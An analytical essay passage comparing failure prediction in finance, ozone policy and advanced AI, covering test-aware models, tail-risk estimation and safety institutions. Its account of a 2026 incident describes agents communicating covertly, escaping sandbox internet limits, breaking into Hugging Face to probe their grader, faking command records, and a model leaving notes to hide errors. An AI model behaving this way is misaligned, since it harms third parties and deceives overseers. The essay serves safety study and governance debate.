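
With an updated model that included borrowers' credit scores, the test would have revealed a capital shortage about a year earlier. If it had also assumed the actual fall in house prices, it would have revealed the shortage by the end of 2006. Frame and colleagues don't blame the regulator for failing to imagine the worst housing bust on record, since a test severe enough to rule out any failure could cost more than it was worth. But the outdated model was avoidable. The law required the regulator to publish the test in enough detail for anyone to reproduce it, which made changes slow and let the companies see which risks it missed.

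Silicon Valley Bank had invested much of its customers' money in long-term, government-backed bonds. These bonds rarely default, but they lose value when interest rates rise, as they did in 2022. At the end of that year the bank reported about $16 billion in equity and $212 billion in assets, a leverage ratio of about 7.5%. Accounting rules let it leave out about $15 billion in losses on bonds it planned to hold to maturity. Subtracting those losses would have left a ratio of about 0.5%.

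On 8 March 2023 the bank announced that it had sold other bonds at a loss and needed new capital. Depositors withdrew $42 billion the next day. The day after that, they asked for another $100 billion, and regulators closed the bank. More than 90% of its deposits were above the insurance limit and so had no guarantee. That weekend the government guaranteed all of the bank's deposits, and the Fed offered banks loans against the full face value of their bonds.

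The Fed had not yet put the bank through its stress test, partly because Congress and the Fed had loosened the rules for banks of its size. The test might not have helped, since the main scenario for 2022 combined a recession with very low interest rates, which would have raised the value of the bonds. A simpler calculation would have exposed the danger. A bond portfolio like the bank's loses roughly 6% of its value for each percentage point that interest rates rise, so a rise of two and a half points would have wiped out most of the equity. The Fed's own review found that its supervisors had seen weaknesses in how the bank managed this risk but had not made the bank fix them quickly enough.

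In September 2026 the Fed voted 6 to 1 to change its stress test again (Campbell, 2026, *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*). It will invite public comment every year on the scenarios and any major changes to its models. From 2028 it will also average each bank's last two results, which should halve the yearly swings in capital requirements (TNOnline, *BC dos EUA encerra alterações para elevar transparência e responsabilidade*). Fed Governor Michael Barr voted against the changes because he thought they would significantly weaken the test. When the Fed proposed in 2025 to publish its models, critics feared that banks would game them (GRIP, *Fed votes to publish supervisory stress test models*).

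The experience with Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac supports these critics. But public comment may catch mistakes, and the Fed can still revise its models each year, whereas the mortgage regulator never revised its own. Averaging has a clearer drawback, because a bank whose results imply a buffer of 3% one year and 5% the next will have to hold only 4% just after its risks have grown.

### Lending outside the banks

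Stricter rules for banks protect the financial system less if borrowers turn to other lenders. The Financial Stability Board, an international body of regulators, estimated that financial firms other than banks held about half of the world's financial assets in 2023. That share overstates how much risk has escaped regulation, because it includes pension funds and insurers, which have their own rules. But it also includes hedge funds and private credit funds (which lend directly to companies), and these usually face no bank-style capital requirements.

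The ECB judges that the reforms since 2008 helped banks withstand later shocks, but warns that trouble at other financial firms could spread to them. For example, a fund might buy $100 million in loans with $20 million from its investors and $80 million borrowed from a bank. The investors would bear the first $20 million of losses, so if the loans lost 30% of their value, the bank would lose $10 million. The Bank of England adds that rising public debt is reducing governments' capacity to respond to future shocks. Both the 2009 test and the rescue of Silicon Valley Bank's depositors relied on that capacity.

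### A treaty that governments could tighten

The Montreal Protocol shows how governments can prevent a harm without knowing when it will occur or how severe it will be. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), used in refrigerators and spray cans, would release chlorine high in the atmosphere and destroy the ozone that shields the Earth from ultraviolet light. Models then predicted a gradual loss of ozone over many decades. In 1985 British scientists reported that springtime ozone over their Antarctic station had already fallen by about a third. The models had not predicted this because they left out chemical reactions on ice particles in polar clouds.

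Governments signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987, before scientists had established what caused the Antarctic ozone hole. They agreed to halve the use of the main CFCs by the end of the century. That would not have been enough, but they also agreed to review the science at least every four years. A two-thirds majority could speed up the cuts for chemicals already on the list, and the change would bind every member without new ratification. By 1992 they had agreed to end CFC production in rich countries by 1996.

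Governments could not have relied on resilience here. One common CFC stays in the atmosphere for about a century on average, so about 60% of it would remain 50 years after emissions stopped. Even with the treaty, scientists do not expect the ozone over Antarctica to return to its 1980 level until about 2066. An early, imperfect limit was therefore better than a perfect one agreed after the damage was fully understood.

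Other features made countries willing to join and comply. A few chemical companies made most of the CFCs and could develop substitutes. Members restricted trade in the chemicals with countries that stayed out. Poorer countries got ten extra years to switch and, from 1990, money to help them do it. The US government calculated that preventing skin cancers would justify the cost even if America acted alone. Monitoring also mattered. In 2018 researchers reported that emissions of one banned CFC were rising again. Others later traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions then fell.

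Carbon dioxide has been harder to control than CFCs in nearly every way. Fossil fuels supply about 80% of the world's energy, so replacing them means changing power stations, vehicles, factories and heating systems. A country that cuts its emissions pays most of the cost itself but shares the benefit with everyone. The 2015 Paris Agreement also provides for regular revision, since countries are supposed to submit stronger pledges every five years, but each country sets its own and no majority can tighten them. Cheap solar panels and batteries are making fossil fuels easier to replace in some uses, as new refrigerants did for CFCs.

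The ozone treaty also benefited from luck. Paul Crutzen, who shared the 1995 Nobel Prize in Chemistry with Molina and Rowland, pointed out that industry could have used bromine instead of chlorine. Bromine destroys ozone far more efficiently, and he thought its use would have caused an ozone hole everywhere and in every season during the 1970s, probably before scientists knew enough to explain it.

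## Can failures of advanced AI be predicted?

Most advanced AI systems rely on language models, programs that learn from enormous amounts of text to predict what comes next. Companies train these models further to answer questions, refuse harmful requests and work as agents, which carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision. Nobody writes the rules that a model follows, so engineers can't read them for mistakes as they can with flight software. To predict how a model will fail, they have to rely on tests, the record of earlier models and reasoning about how it might do harm.

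### Smooth trends and sudden abilities

Developers can forecast a new model's average error in predicting text quite well, because it falls along a smooth curve as they add data and computing power. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen, 2025) contrasts this with the practical abilities a model gains along the way, which are much harder to foresee. In 2020, OpenAI's GPT-3, which was larger than earlier models but had much the same design, turned out to be able to learn a new task from a few examples. The mathematician Terence Tao expected the problems in FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics, to "resist AIs for several years at least". Earlier models had solved 2% of them, and OpenAI's o3 then solved more than 25%. In September 2026, QbitAI reported that GPT-6 Astra, a newer OpenAI model, had scored 97.6% on the hardest tier.

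A forecaster can be fairly confident that next year's AI agents will handle longer tasks, but still not know what new kinds of misbehaviour will come with them.

People can also forecast a trend correctly and miss how companies will respond to it. *We might be missing some key feature of AI takeoff*, a forum post, describes how early discussions of AI risk focused on whether an AI could escape from a sealed computer onto the internet. Companies instead connected their systems to the internet because customers found them more useful that way. A commenter replied that Sotala and Yampolskiy had described this commercial incentive in 2015, though their warning, like many that precede accidents, is easier to find in hindsight.

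### Perrow's grid and many copies of one model

Bianchi, Cercas Curry and Hovy (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence Accidents Waiting to Happen?*, placed AI on Perrow's grid of complexity and coupling. They judged it highly complex. Older translation programs worked in stages that programmers could check one at a time, whereas newer ones translate in a single step that nobody can follow. But they didn't consider AI tightly coupled yet, because few systems fed one model's output into another. They expected this to change, and concluded that a normal accident would eventually happen.

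They also added two features to Perrow's grid. Few organisations can build a reactor, but almost anyone can run an AI model, so accidents could start in many more places. And people accept AI systems that work only some of the time, or only on the kind of data the developers tested. Their forecast has the same weakness as Perrow's, since it gives neither a rate nor a date. But they were right about the direction. By 2026 OpenAI was running more than a thousand agents at a time on shared computers.

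Copies of one model also share its faults. Suppose 100 hospitals each use an AI system that has a 1% chance of failing badly in a given year. If the failures are independent, the chance that ten or more systems fail in the same year is about 1 in 13 million. If all the hospitals use the same model and one fault disables every copy, the chance that all 100 fail in the same year is 1 in 100. The expected number of failures is one a year in both cases, so the average doesn't show the difference.

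Kolt and colleagues cite evidence that faults spread across tasks as well as copies. For example, models that produced insecure code tended to give malicious advice in unrelated conversations. Companies increasingly use one model to check another, and if both have the same blind spot, the checker may miss the other's mistakes. Models from different developers should share fewer faults, but Knight and Leveson's experiment with 27 versions of one program suggests that they will still share some.

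### No failures in 10,000 tests

Suppose an agent completes 10,000 test runs without a serious failure. By the rule of three, its true failure rate could still be as high as 3 in 10,000. If customers then use it 100 million times, it could fail up to 30,000 times. To lower that limit to three failures, the developer would need 100 million test runs without a serious failure, one for each customer use.

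Tests also have to allow for chance, because a model can answer the same question differently each time. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave five small models 313 harmful requests. For each request, they first generated a single answer by picking the most likely token at each step, then sampled 10,000 answers.

| Model | Harmful single answer | At least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
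|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% of requests | 99.5% of requests |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Llama-3.1-8B and Phi-4 looked almost equally safe when researchers sampled one answer per request. With repeated sampling, Llama gave harmful answers to nearly three times as many requests. These models are much smaller than the leading ones, so the percentages don't carry over, but testing a leading model only once per question has the same flaw.

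A record of safe use also goes out of date quickly. The computing power that developers use to train a model grew four- to fivefold a year between 2010 and 2024, according to Kolt and colleagues. Even 10,000 failure-free runs of last year's model are therefore weak evidence about a more capable one.

### Models that recognise a test

A language model may pick up clues that it is being tested and behave differently, whereas a reactor behaves the same way whether or not an inspector is watching. Suppose a model misbehaves once in 1,000 uses but never when it recognises a test, and it recognises 90% of tests. In 10,000 tests, it would behave as it does in ordinary use in only 1,000, and there is a 37% chance that none of those would reveal a failure. The developer might then release a model that fails 100,000 times in 100 million uses. If the model recognised no tests, the same 10,000 tests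 would almost certainly expose the problem.

This resembles a problem in finance, where people react to forecasts about them. It may be worse for AI in one respect, because a regulator knows that bankers read the rules, while a developer usually doesn't know what share of its tests a model recognises and so can't correct for it. Developers can make tests more realistic or use records of real conversations, but a more capable model may also be better at spotting the remaining differences from real use.

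### Extrapolating from small tests

Researchers have found ways to learn more from each test. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, estimate how likely each question is to produce a harmful answer, instead of just recording whether it did. A few questions are far more dangerous than the rest, and the more questions people ask, the more dangerous the worst of them is likely to be. If p is the probability of a harmful answer to the worst of n questions, they found that roughly

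−ln p = C / n^k

where the test results determine C and k. In a hypothetical test, the worst of 100 questions typically has a one in a million chance of producing a harmful answer, and the worst of 1,000 has a 1 in 10,000 chance. Each tenfold increase in questions therefore reduces −ln p by a third, which gives these forecasts.

| Questions asked | Chance of a harmful answer to the worst one |
|---|---|
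| 100 (tested) | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1,000 (tested) | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 (forecast) | About 1 in 460 |
| 100,000 (forecast) | About 1 in 60 |

Someone who looked only at the tests would see no harmful answers and might think the model was safe. Jones and colleagues tried the method on several versions of Anthropic's Claude, using questions meant to extract dangerous chemical and biological information. When they used 900 questions to predict the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value, compared with 72% across all test sizes. The method underestimated the danger about a third of the time, while a simpler statistical method did so 72% of the time.

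Angell and colleagues reduce the number of answers needed to estimate how often a model responds harmfully to a single question. They alter a copy of the model so that it misbehaves more often, and then correct for the alteration. Suppose the altered copy gives harmful answers 20% of the time, and each of those answers is 2,000 times less likely to come from the original. The original's rate is then 0.2 / 2,000, or 1 in 10,000. A tester who took 500 answers from the altered copy would see about 100 harmful ones, whereas 500 from the original would probably include none. In their experiments, the estimates matched those from ordinary sampling but required 10 to 20 times fewer answers.

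Both methods are real progress, but they work best for failures that somebody has already thought of and can recognise in a short answer. Jones and colleagues extrapolated to at most 1,000 times as many questions as they had tested. They assumed that people would keep asking the same kinds, but people who want harmful information change their approach when it fails. Angell and colleagues found that rewording a question innocently could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. Neither study covers agents that work together for days.

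### Risk assessment without separable parts

Nuclear engineers can build a fault tree because a reactor has pumps and valves with known failure rates. In *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025) point out that nobody can usefully divide a modern AI model into such parts. They compare the assessor's task to modelling a control system that could rewrite its own logic while running.

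Their alternative starts with the system's abilities, knowledge and access. Assessors trace how each of these could lead to harm, and work backwards from possible harms to the abilities they would require. They then estimate the likelihood and severity of each path in broad bands, such as factors of ten, and write down their assumptions. This should catch some dangers that a list of familiar scenarios would miss. But nobody can yet check whether the estimates are right, because the catastrophes have not happened.

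Combining the probabilities of the steps on a path is also difficult. Suppose an attack requires an AI system to complete four steps, and experts give it a 10% chance of completing each one. If the steps are independent, the whole attack has a 1 in 10,000 chance of succeeding. If a system that can do the first step can nearly always do the others, the chance is close to 1 in 10. Jackson and colleagues, who held a workshop with 22 experts, found that most current risk models assume independence even though AI abilities tend to improve together. Estimating how the quantities in a model depend on each other is laborious, since ten uncertain quantities form 45 pairs.

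The workshop raised other problems too. Risk models usually describe a fixed attack against a fixed defence, although attackers and defenders both adapt. They also cover only some of the ways AI could do harm, so their totals are best read as lower limits. The models are therefore more useful for choosing between precautions than for showing that a system is safe. Some researchers save time by using language models in place of human experts, but this relies on the same kind of system whose risk is being estimated.

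Jackson and colleagues suggest checking parts of a risk model against experiments. For example, researchers could measure how much better novice hackers do with an AI system than without one, and compare the result with the risk model's assumption. They also point out that several models may agree on which precaution helps most even if their estimates of total damage differ widely. Defenders of probabilistic risk assessment make much the same argument about reactors.

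### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit weaknesses in software. Each agent was supposed to work alone, without internet access. Instead, about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Cotra (2026) reports these figures in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*. She was one of three outside investigators from METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents broke into Hugging Face's servers on 11 July and obtained a limited amount of private data. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion.

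People had foreseen this general kind of failure for years. AI systems often find unintended ways to get a high score, which researchers call reward hacking. In OpenAI's own example, from about a decade earlier, a program playing a boat-racing game learned to circle and collect targets instead of finishing the race.

The path was much harder to foresee. Cotra already knew when she began the investigation that OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, but she was still wrong about five major features of the attack. She had expected a few agents acting separately and communicating little, and thought they wanted to steal answers. She had not expected agents to sacrifice their own tasks to help others, or to seriously try to falsify records of their actions.

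Cotra found that most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face wanted information about the program that scored their answers. In a summary of the investigation, Greenblatt (2026), another of the investigators, reports that the agents had found a general way to cheat within four hours. But they expected the scoring program to check how they had got their answers. OpenAI's version made no such check, so the attack could not have improved their scores. Knowing that they were in a test gave these agents a reason to attack instead of making them behave better. Their motive also shows that a plausible first explanation can mislead, since Fortune (2026) described them in late July as looking for answers in Hugging Face's datasets.

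Nobody seems to have estimated beforehand how often such a thing would happen. Rates for single agents would have been misleading anyway. Suppose each of 1,200 agents has a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding a way onto the internet. If the agents can't communicate, one or two will probably succeed. The chance that at least one does is about 70%, and if it can tell the others, all 1,200 may do the same.

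The timing was more predictable than in most of the accidents in other fields, at least for people inside OpenAI. An agent left the first message for others on 12 May. In late May an internal team saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission. On 5 July, after the agents' activity caused an outage, security staff began repairs that incidentally erased the messages. But the leaders of the response didn't know how significant the communication was, and the tests resumed. By 8 July the agents had found new ways to communicate and get online. Anyone who had known on 5 July what the other team saw in May could have predicted with high confidence that the agents would communicate and get online again within weeks. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several such signs.

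The incident fits Perrow's theory only in part. A shared server connected agents that were supposed to be independent, a typical unplanned interaction. But OpenAI had about two months to intervene, and the way information stayed scattered between teams looks more like Turner's incubation period.

The evidence is still incomplete. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) rests on six days of work at OpenAI's offices, and OpenAI asked the investigators to look only at 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). METR has since called for deeper investigations of such incidents, including whether training reinforced the behaviour or it emerged suddenly, as The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports. OpenAI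 has partly answered this by finding that forbidden communication and agents' attempts to probe the computers around them became more common during a training run that contributed to the main model involved. But it found this with a monitoring program it had improved using lessons from the incident, so it might not have seen the trend beforehand.

### Other incidents in 2026

On 30 July, according to Anadolu Agency, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations during badly configured security tests, the earliest in April. This was the same kind of failure at a different company. A forecaster who estimated the base rate from public reports in June would have missed these cases. After July, anyone could reasonably have expected more such failures. In September Reuters reported that Anthropic had disclosed a fourth hacking incident. On 20 September, according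 to Press Trust of India, an agent in an OpenAI training run got round limits on internet access and consulted an outside chatbot. That was much less serious than the attack on Hugging Face, but it happened after OpenAI had tightened its controls.

The most successful prediction came from OpenAI's tests of GPT-6.1 Astra. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported in September that the company had shelved a public release planned for October because the model did not reliably stay within its permissions. The tests identified this kind of failure before the model reached customers. But because OpenAI didn't release the model, nobody can find out how often it would have failed in public or how much harm it would have done.

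At the end of August 2026, Cotra wrote that within six months, leading agents would probably be able to set up a hidden operation inside an AI company and keep it running. She did not claim that AI would seize power in that time, as some readers thought. Because her forecast is about what agents could do, it may be right even if no such operation comes to light by March 2027. A version that people could score might give a 10% chance that, before 1 March 2027, an AI company will report that agents kept running on its computers for a week without permission.

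### What cheap copies make possible

AI developers have advantages that nuclear engineers and bank regulators lack. They can make exact copies of a model, put them in the same situation thousands of times and change one detail at a time. Reactor designers can't test meltdowns this way. Many models also write out their reasoning before they act, and researchers can examine and alter the calculations inside them, as Angell and colleagues did. Repairs can be easier too, because a developer that corrects a fault can update every copy it runs, whereas an airline has to repair its aircraft one by one.

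Investigators of the Hugging Face incident used several of these advantages. OpenAI could search its training records for early signs of the behaviour and read what agents had written while deciding what to do. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* concludes that the safeguards on its public products would have identified the agents' actions as unsafe. If so, a known precaution could have helped even though nobody had predicted the attack. The company had not applied the same level of safeguards to these tests, partly because it wanted to see what the models could do.

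Testing AI agents has limits, however. OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents both did their damage during tests, and the Chernobyl accident also began with a test of a safety system. Records can also be unreliable. In about 7% of the transcripts that METR's team studied, agents had pretended to run one command while running another. The cases the team found were fairly obvious, but it could not rule out better-hidden ones. Finally, replaying one agent's work may not reproduce what happened when 1,200 agents influenced each other and the outside world.

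Testing forecasts is most promising for failures that are frequent and easy to recognise. Before each release, a developer could publish a forecast, such as how often the model will give dangerous chemical instructions in its first 100 million uses, then check it against a random sample of real conversations. Engineers needed decades of reactor operation to find out that the Reactor Safety Study's estimate was probably too low, but a few weeks might be enough to test a forecast about a common failure of a widely used AI system. Jones and colleagues think their method could also warn a developer during use that a harmful answer is becoming likely.

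## Which safety institutions could work for advanced AI

Even a well-tested forecast of how often a model gives dangerous instructions doesn't prevent the harm. Other industries have relied on institutions such as accident investigators and peer inspectors, and many people want to copy these for AI. People discussing AI risk online were already looking to other fields in 2013, when they proposed nuclear weapons, climate change and the 2008 financial crisis as analogies. One of them asked whether AI was more like CFCs, which were fairly cheap to give up, or carbon dioxide emissions, which are not.

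An argument for copying an institution has three premises:

1. The institution reduced failures in another industry.
2. It did so because certain conditions held there.
3. Those conditions hold for AI, or people can create them.

All three premises are open to doubt. For example, nobody has separated INPO's effect on reactor safety from the regulator's. If the premises have probabilities of 80%, 70% and 40%, each assuming the ones before it are true, the argument has about a 22% chance of being sound. That may be enough to justify building a cheap institution, but it isn't enough to justify relying on one.

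### Reporting incidents

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest AI developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's emergency services office within 15 days. If people are in imminent danger, developers must alert the authorities within 24 hours. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful models to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office.

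SB 53 is mainly a system for reporting accidents, whereas aviation learned a great deal from near misses. Most of the law's incident categories require death, injury or catastrophic harm. The exception is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, which counts only if the deception materially increases catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. The agents that broke into Hugging Face injured nobody and were taking a test of hacking skill, so lawyers could dispute whether the law covers such a case.

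AI companies seem to have many near misses. California sued OpenAI in November, and Attorney General Rob Bonta described the Hugging Face attack as one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. This is an allegation, but if the count is roughly right, investigators would have far more cases to study than there have been nuclear meltdowns.

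The lawsuit also shows why companies may need protection when they report their own incidents. Pilots report their own mistakes partly because the FAA waives the penalty. SB 53 bars retaliation against employees who warn of catastrophic dangers, but it gives companies no similar protection for reporting incidents. A company that expects its incidents to be listed in a lawsuit has a reason to define "incident" narrowly. Barkett and colleagues recommend an anonymous, no-fault reporting system like the ASRS. They also recommend an independent investigator like the NTSB, which wouldn't need the developer's cooperation to get access or take money from the companies it examines. In the Hugging Face case, by contrast, OpenAI chose which week the outside investigators would examine.

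Aviation suggests that lawsuits can coexist with learning from accidents without assigning blame, since the law keeps NTSB reports out of damages cases. AI companies also voluntarily disclose some embarrassing findings. For example, OpenAI published evidence that one of its models had left notes during training advising future versions to hide errors from users, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. Of the institutions considered here, incident reporting probably needs the fewest changes to work for AI.

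### Inspectors inside the companies

David Victor, the INPO adviser, proposed in September 2026 that AI companies build their own version of INPO. He argued in the Los Angeles Times that INPO succeeded because it focused on learning about risks and left punishment to others. He would start with a few big firms working in the United States and add more later. Companies are unlikely to lend their key engineers to rivals, so he would hire specialists who worry about AI and pay them well enough to stay.

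In September the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI, Dario Amodei and Sam Altman, promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies with access like an employee's. Six people from METR now do so at Anthropic, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. They have roughly the same access as the company's own risk assessment teams, except to customer data, legally privileged material and the design of the models. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but can't veto METR's findings, and METR can challenge the redactions in public. Other evaluators have weaker rights. For example, SecureBio, which is reviewing Anthropic's work on biological and chemical weapons, needs approval to publish.

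OpenAI's programme is narrower. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as assessors. Apollo is sending six people for four months, while Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week visit. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded a safety research group, said that only two of the four assessors seem to be allowed to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal chat. If an employee who is not on an approved list approaches Apollo, its staff must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that no standards for such work exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the arrangement.

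Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but concludes that the terms fall short of what Altman promised. He seems to be right, and the missing access is important because the warning signs before the Hugging Face attack were scattered across teams at OpenAI. An inspector with a list of approved contacts and no access to the chat could easily have missed the connection between those signs too.

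Evaluators who work inside the company still have a large advantage over those who test only finished models. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that the behaviour behind the attack arose well before release, so a test of the final version could not have caught it.

Jacob Krell, a security consultant quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, objects that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab" and expects them to spend most of their time keeping up with documents. But an INPO inspection takes only about 80 person-weeks, while six people working full time for four months would put in about 100. The number of inspectors may therefore matter less than what they know. INPO's teams have seen dozens of similar plants that change little between visits,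 whereas METR's staff are working out what a well-run AI company looks like while the models keep changing.

Krell compares the evaluators unfavourably with bank examiners, who work in large teams with decades of practice. According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, Anthropic had made the comparison itself and admitted that it was imperfect. Bank examiners also have a regulator behind them that can give orders, while an embedded evaluator can only publish.

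Independence is harder to secure. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) sets the standard that evaluators should hold no shares in the company they examine, but the company still chooses them. American nuclear companies all pay for the same inspectors, so none can switch to more lenient ones. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), each of the two firms is expected to invest at least $1 billion over five years, or about $400 million a year together, which is four times INPO's budget in 2010. But Accenture also earns money by helping clients deploy AI, and Anthropic acknowledges that there is no settled system for funding such work.

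The nearest equivalent in AI is METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which assessed the risks from agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. All four let METR study their most capable internal models. An assessor who has seen several companies can notice when one is worse run than the rest. However, participation was voluntary, as is the White House accord that six companies signed in September. The accord provides for external auditors, but nobody can enforce it in court, according to press reports. Illinois's audit law is more promising in this respect, because a company can't cancel a legal duty when an auditor becomes inconvenient.

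AI companies may also lack the shared interest that held INPO together. Suppose an accident at one developer leads to new rules that cost a rival $2 billion, but the rival gets $3 billion in business from customers who switch. The rival gains $1 billion overall, so it has no financial reason to pay for inspections. Victor doubts that any incident so far has been serious enough to unite the industry. He also thinks the US government has lost its ability to intervene credibly, and INPO depended on the threat of intervention.

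### Safety cases for training runs

OpenAI announced in September 2026 that it was working towards safety cases for training its most advanced models. Training is a sensible place to start because models can do harm before anyone releases them. Apollo will examine four claims that could form the core of such a case, as Mowshowitz quotes them:

- Training did not reward the model for subverting its developer's controls.
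- Demanding tests do not provoke subversion.
- Models have not attempted it while OpenAI used them internally.
- If a model reasoned about subversion, OpenAI would be able to detect it.

The claim about detection matters more than the others. Suppose a reviewer thinks there is a 20% chance that a model would try to subvert its controls, and then sees months of clean records. If the monitors had a 90% chance of catching an attempt, the reviewer's estimate should fall to about 2%. If they had only a 30% chance, it should fall to about 15%, because the clean records would be very weak evidence.

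Developers can test their monitors by simulating attempts at subversion and counting how often the monitors detect them. According to Kumari's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*, OpenAI has tested its monitors against recorded and simulated incidents, including some in which agents tried to disable the monitors. An oil company can't rehearse an explosion this way. But a capable model might hide its intentions in ways that nobody thought to simulate.

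Outside review has already changed at least one such argument. Anthropic published a report arguing that the risk of catastrophe from its models automating AI research was very low. METR (2026) reviewed the argument and expected Anthropic to revise the public version in line with the review. Safety cases ought to work this way, but a North Sea operator can't run a platform until a regulator accepts its case, while an AI developer decides for itself whether its own argument is good enough.

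Reviewers also have little independently checked research to draw on. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, assessed ten papers on alignment, the problem of making AI systems act as people intend. None cited an independent check of its central claim, though nine discussed their own limitations seriously. The sample is tiny and Navaie was the only assessor, so the true share with such a check could be as high as 28%. Even that would be low for evidence a developer might rely on when deciding to continue training.

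### Staged release, liability and pauses

Staged release can protect the public from common faults in a model, as it does with other software, but it would not have helped Hugging Face, because the agents attacked during a test. Barkett and colleagues add that it matters whether a company proceeds or waits by default. If it moves to the next stage unless somebody proves that the model is dangerous, it reverses the burden of proof, as happened before the Challenger launch.

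Liability gives companies a reason to take precautions that nobody has thought to require, but it works poorly when the damage would exceed what the company can pay. Suppose a developer worth $100 billion runs a 1 in 1,000 risk of causing $1 trillion in damage. The expected damage is $1 billion, but the company can lose only what it has, so its own expected loss is $100 million. It has no financial reason to spend more than that on prevention. Requiring insurance would help, but insurers set prices from past claims, and there are none for the worst kinds of AI accident.

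US law makes every nuclear reactor owner help pay for the damage from an accident at one plant if it exceeds that plant's own insurance. A similar pool for AI would make each developer help pay for its rivals' accidents, which would create some of the shared interest in safety that peer inspection needs.

A company can pause work on AI without forecasting a failure or pricing the risk. In August, OpenAI stopped one kind of training for two weeks, and Anthropic reported pausing its riskier training environments for several weeks. After an agent got round limits on internet access on 20 September, OpenAI announced that it would pause other training and testing in which its most capable models used tools. These decisions show that companies can stop when they are worried, but not what a company would do if stopping meant losing its lead. A developer two months ahead of its rivals would still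 be ahead after a two-week pause, but a six-month pause would put it four months behind.

Waiting for better evidence before pausing can also be a mistake. Kolt and colleagues compare AI to a pandemic, in which closing borders helps most at the beginning, when officials know least. They recommend rules that adapt to new information, but find that the main AI governance frameworks don't specify what information should lead to a change. Companies could fill this gap by agreeing on triggers in advance. For example, they could agree to pause if an agent reaches the internet without permission, and to resume only after outsiders confirm the repair.

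### Are AI companies drifting?

All of these arrangements depend on companies keeping to them when they become expensive. Barkett and colleagues argue that AI companies are already drifting as NASA did. The companies compete fiercely, treat each release without a catastrophe as evidence that the next will be safe, and separate safety staff from decision-makers. They also write, apply and enforce their own safety policies, much as Boeing employees did certification work on the FAA's behalf. The paper cites a review of 33 studies that found similar drift in oil and gas, nuclear power, aviation, healthcare and rail.

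Kroll and colleagues describe a related danger, symbolic compliance, in which people carry out safety procedures for their own sake, even though the procedures no longer reduce risk. They also recall that Boeing defended the 737 MAX's flight-control software by citing its good record on a military tanker, although the two versions differed in important ways. An AI developer makes the same kind of argument when it cites last year's model as evidence that this year's is safe.

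OpenAI's pauses are evidence against the claim of drift. NASA kept flying after it found damaged seals, whereas OpenAI stopped some of its training when it found misbehaving agents. It also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because of test results, before any customer was harmed. But OpenAI had missed warnings for about two months before it took these actions. It later fired three employees who worked on safety. They have since said they fear that OpenAI is retreating from its promise on embedded evaluators, according to Boise State Public Radio. The dismissals may have had other causes, and if OpenAI is narrowing the terms of the evaluator programme, it may have practical reasons, since the programme is new and still being worked out.

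Barkett and colleagues concede that evidence consistent with drift doesn't prove it, and that AI companies are much more aware of the danger than NASA or Boeing were. They suggest checking whether changes to companies' safety policies follow new information about safety, which would suggest learning, or moves by competitors, which would suggest drift.

Anthropic's policy change of February 2026 is a good case for this test. The company dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Under the new policy, it would not pause without a significant lead over its competitors, according to Semafor. On one reading, this is drift. Anthropic removed a limit it had set in advance because of what other companies were doing, not because it had found its models to be safer.

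The other reading is that Anthropic had learned the old pledge could backfire. If the most careful developer stops alone, less careful ones take the lead, and the world may be no safer. The new policy also introduced regular risk reports, which gave outsiders such as METR an argument to examine. Anthropic did pause some of its training in August.

The stated reason concerns competitors, so it fits the prediction of drift better. But the test can't distinguish a sound strategic argument from a convenient one, because both would refer to competition. The risk reports will be better evidence. If one of them leads Anthropic to delay a model even though the delay significantly weakens its competitive position, the second reading will look much stronger.

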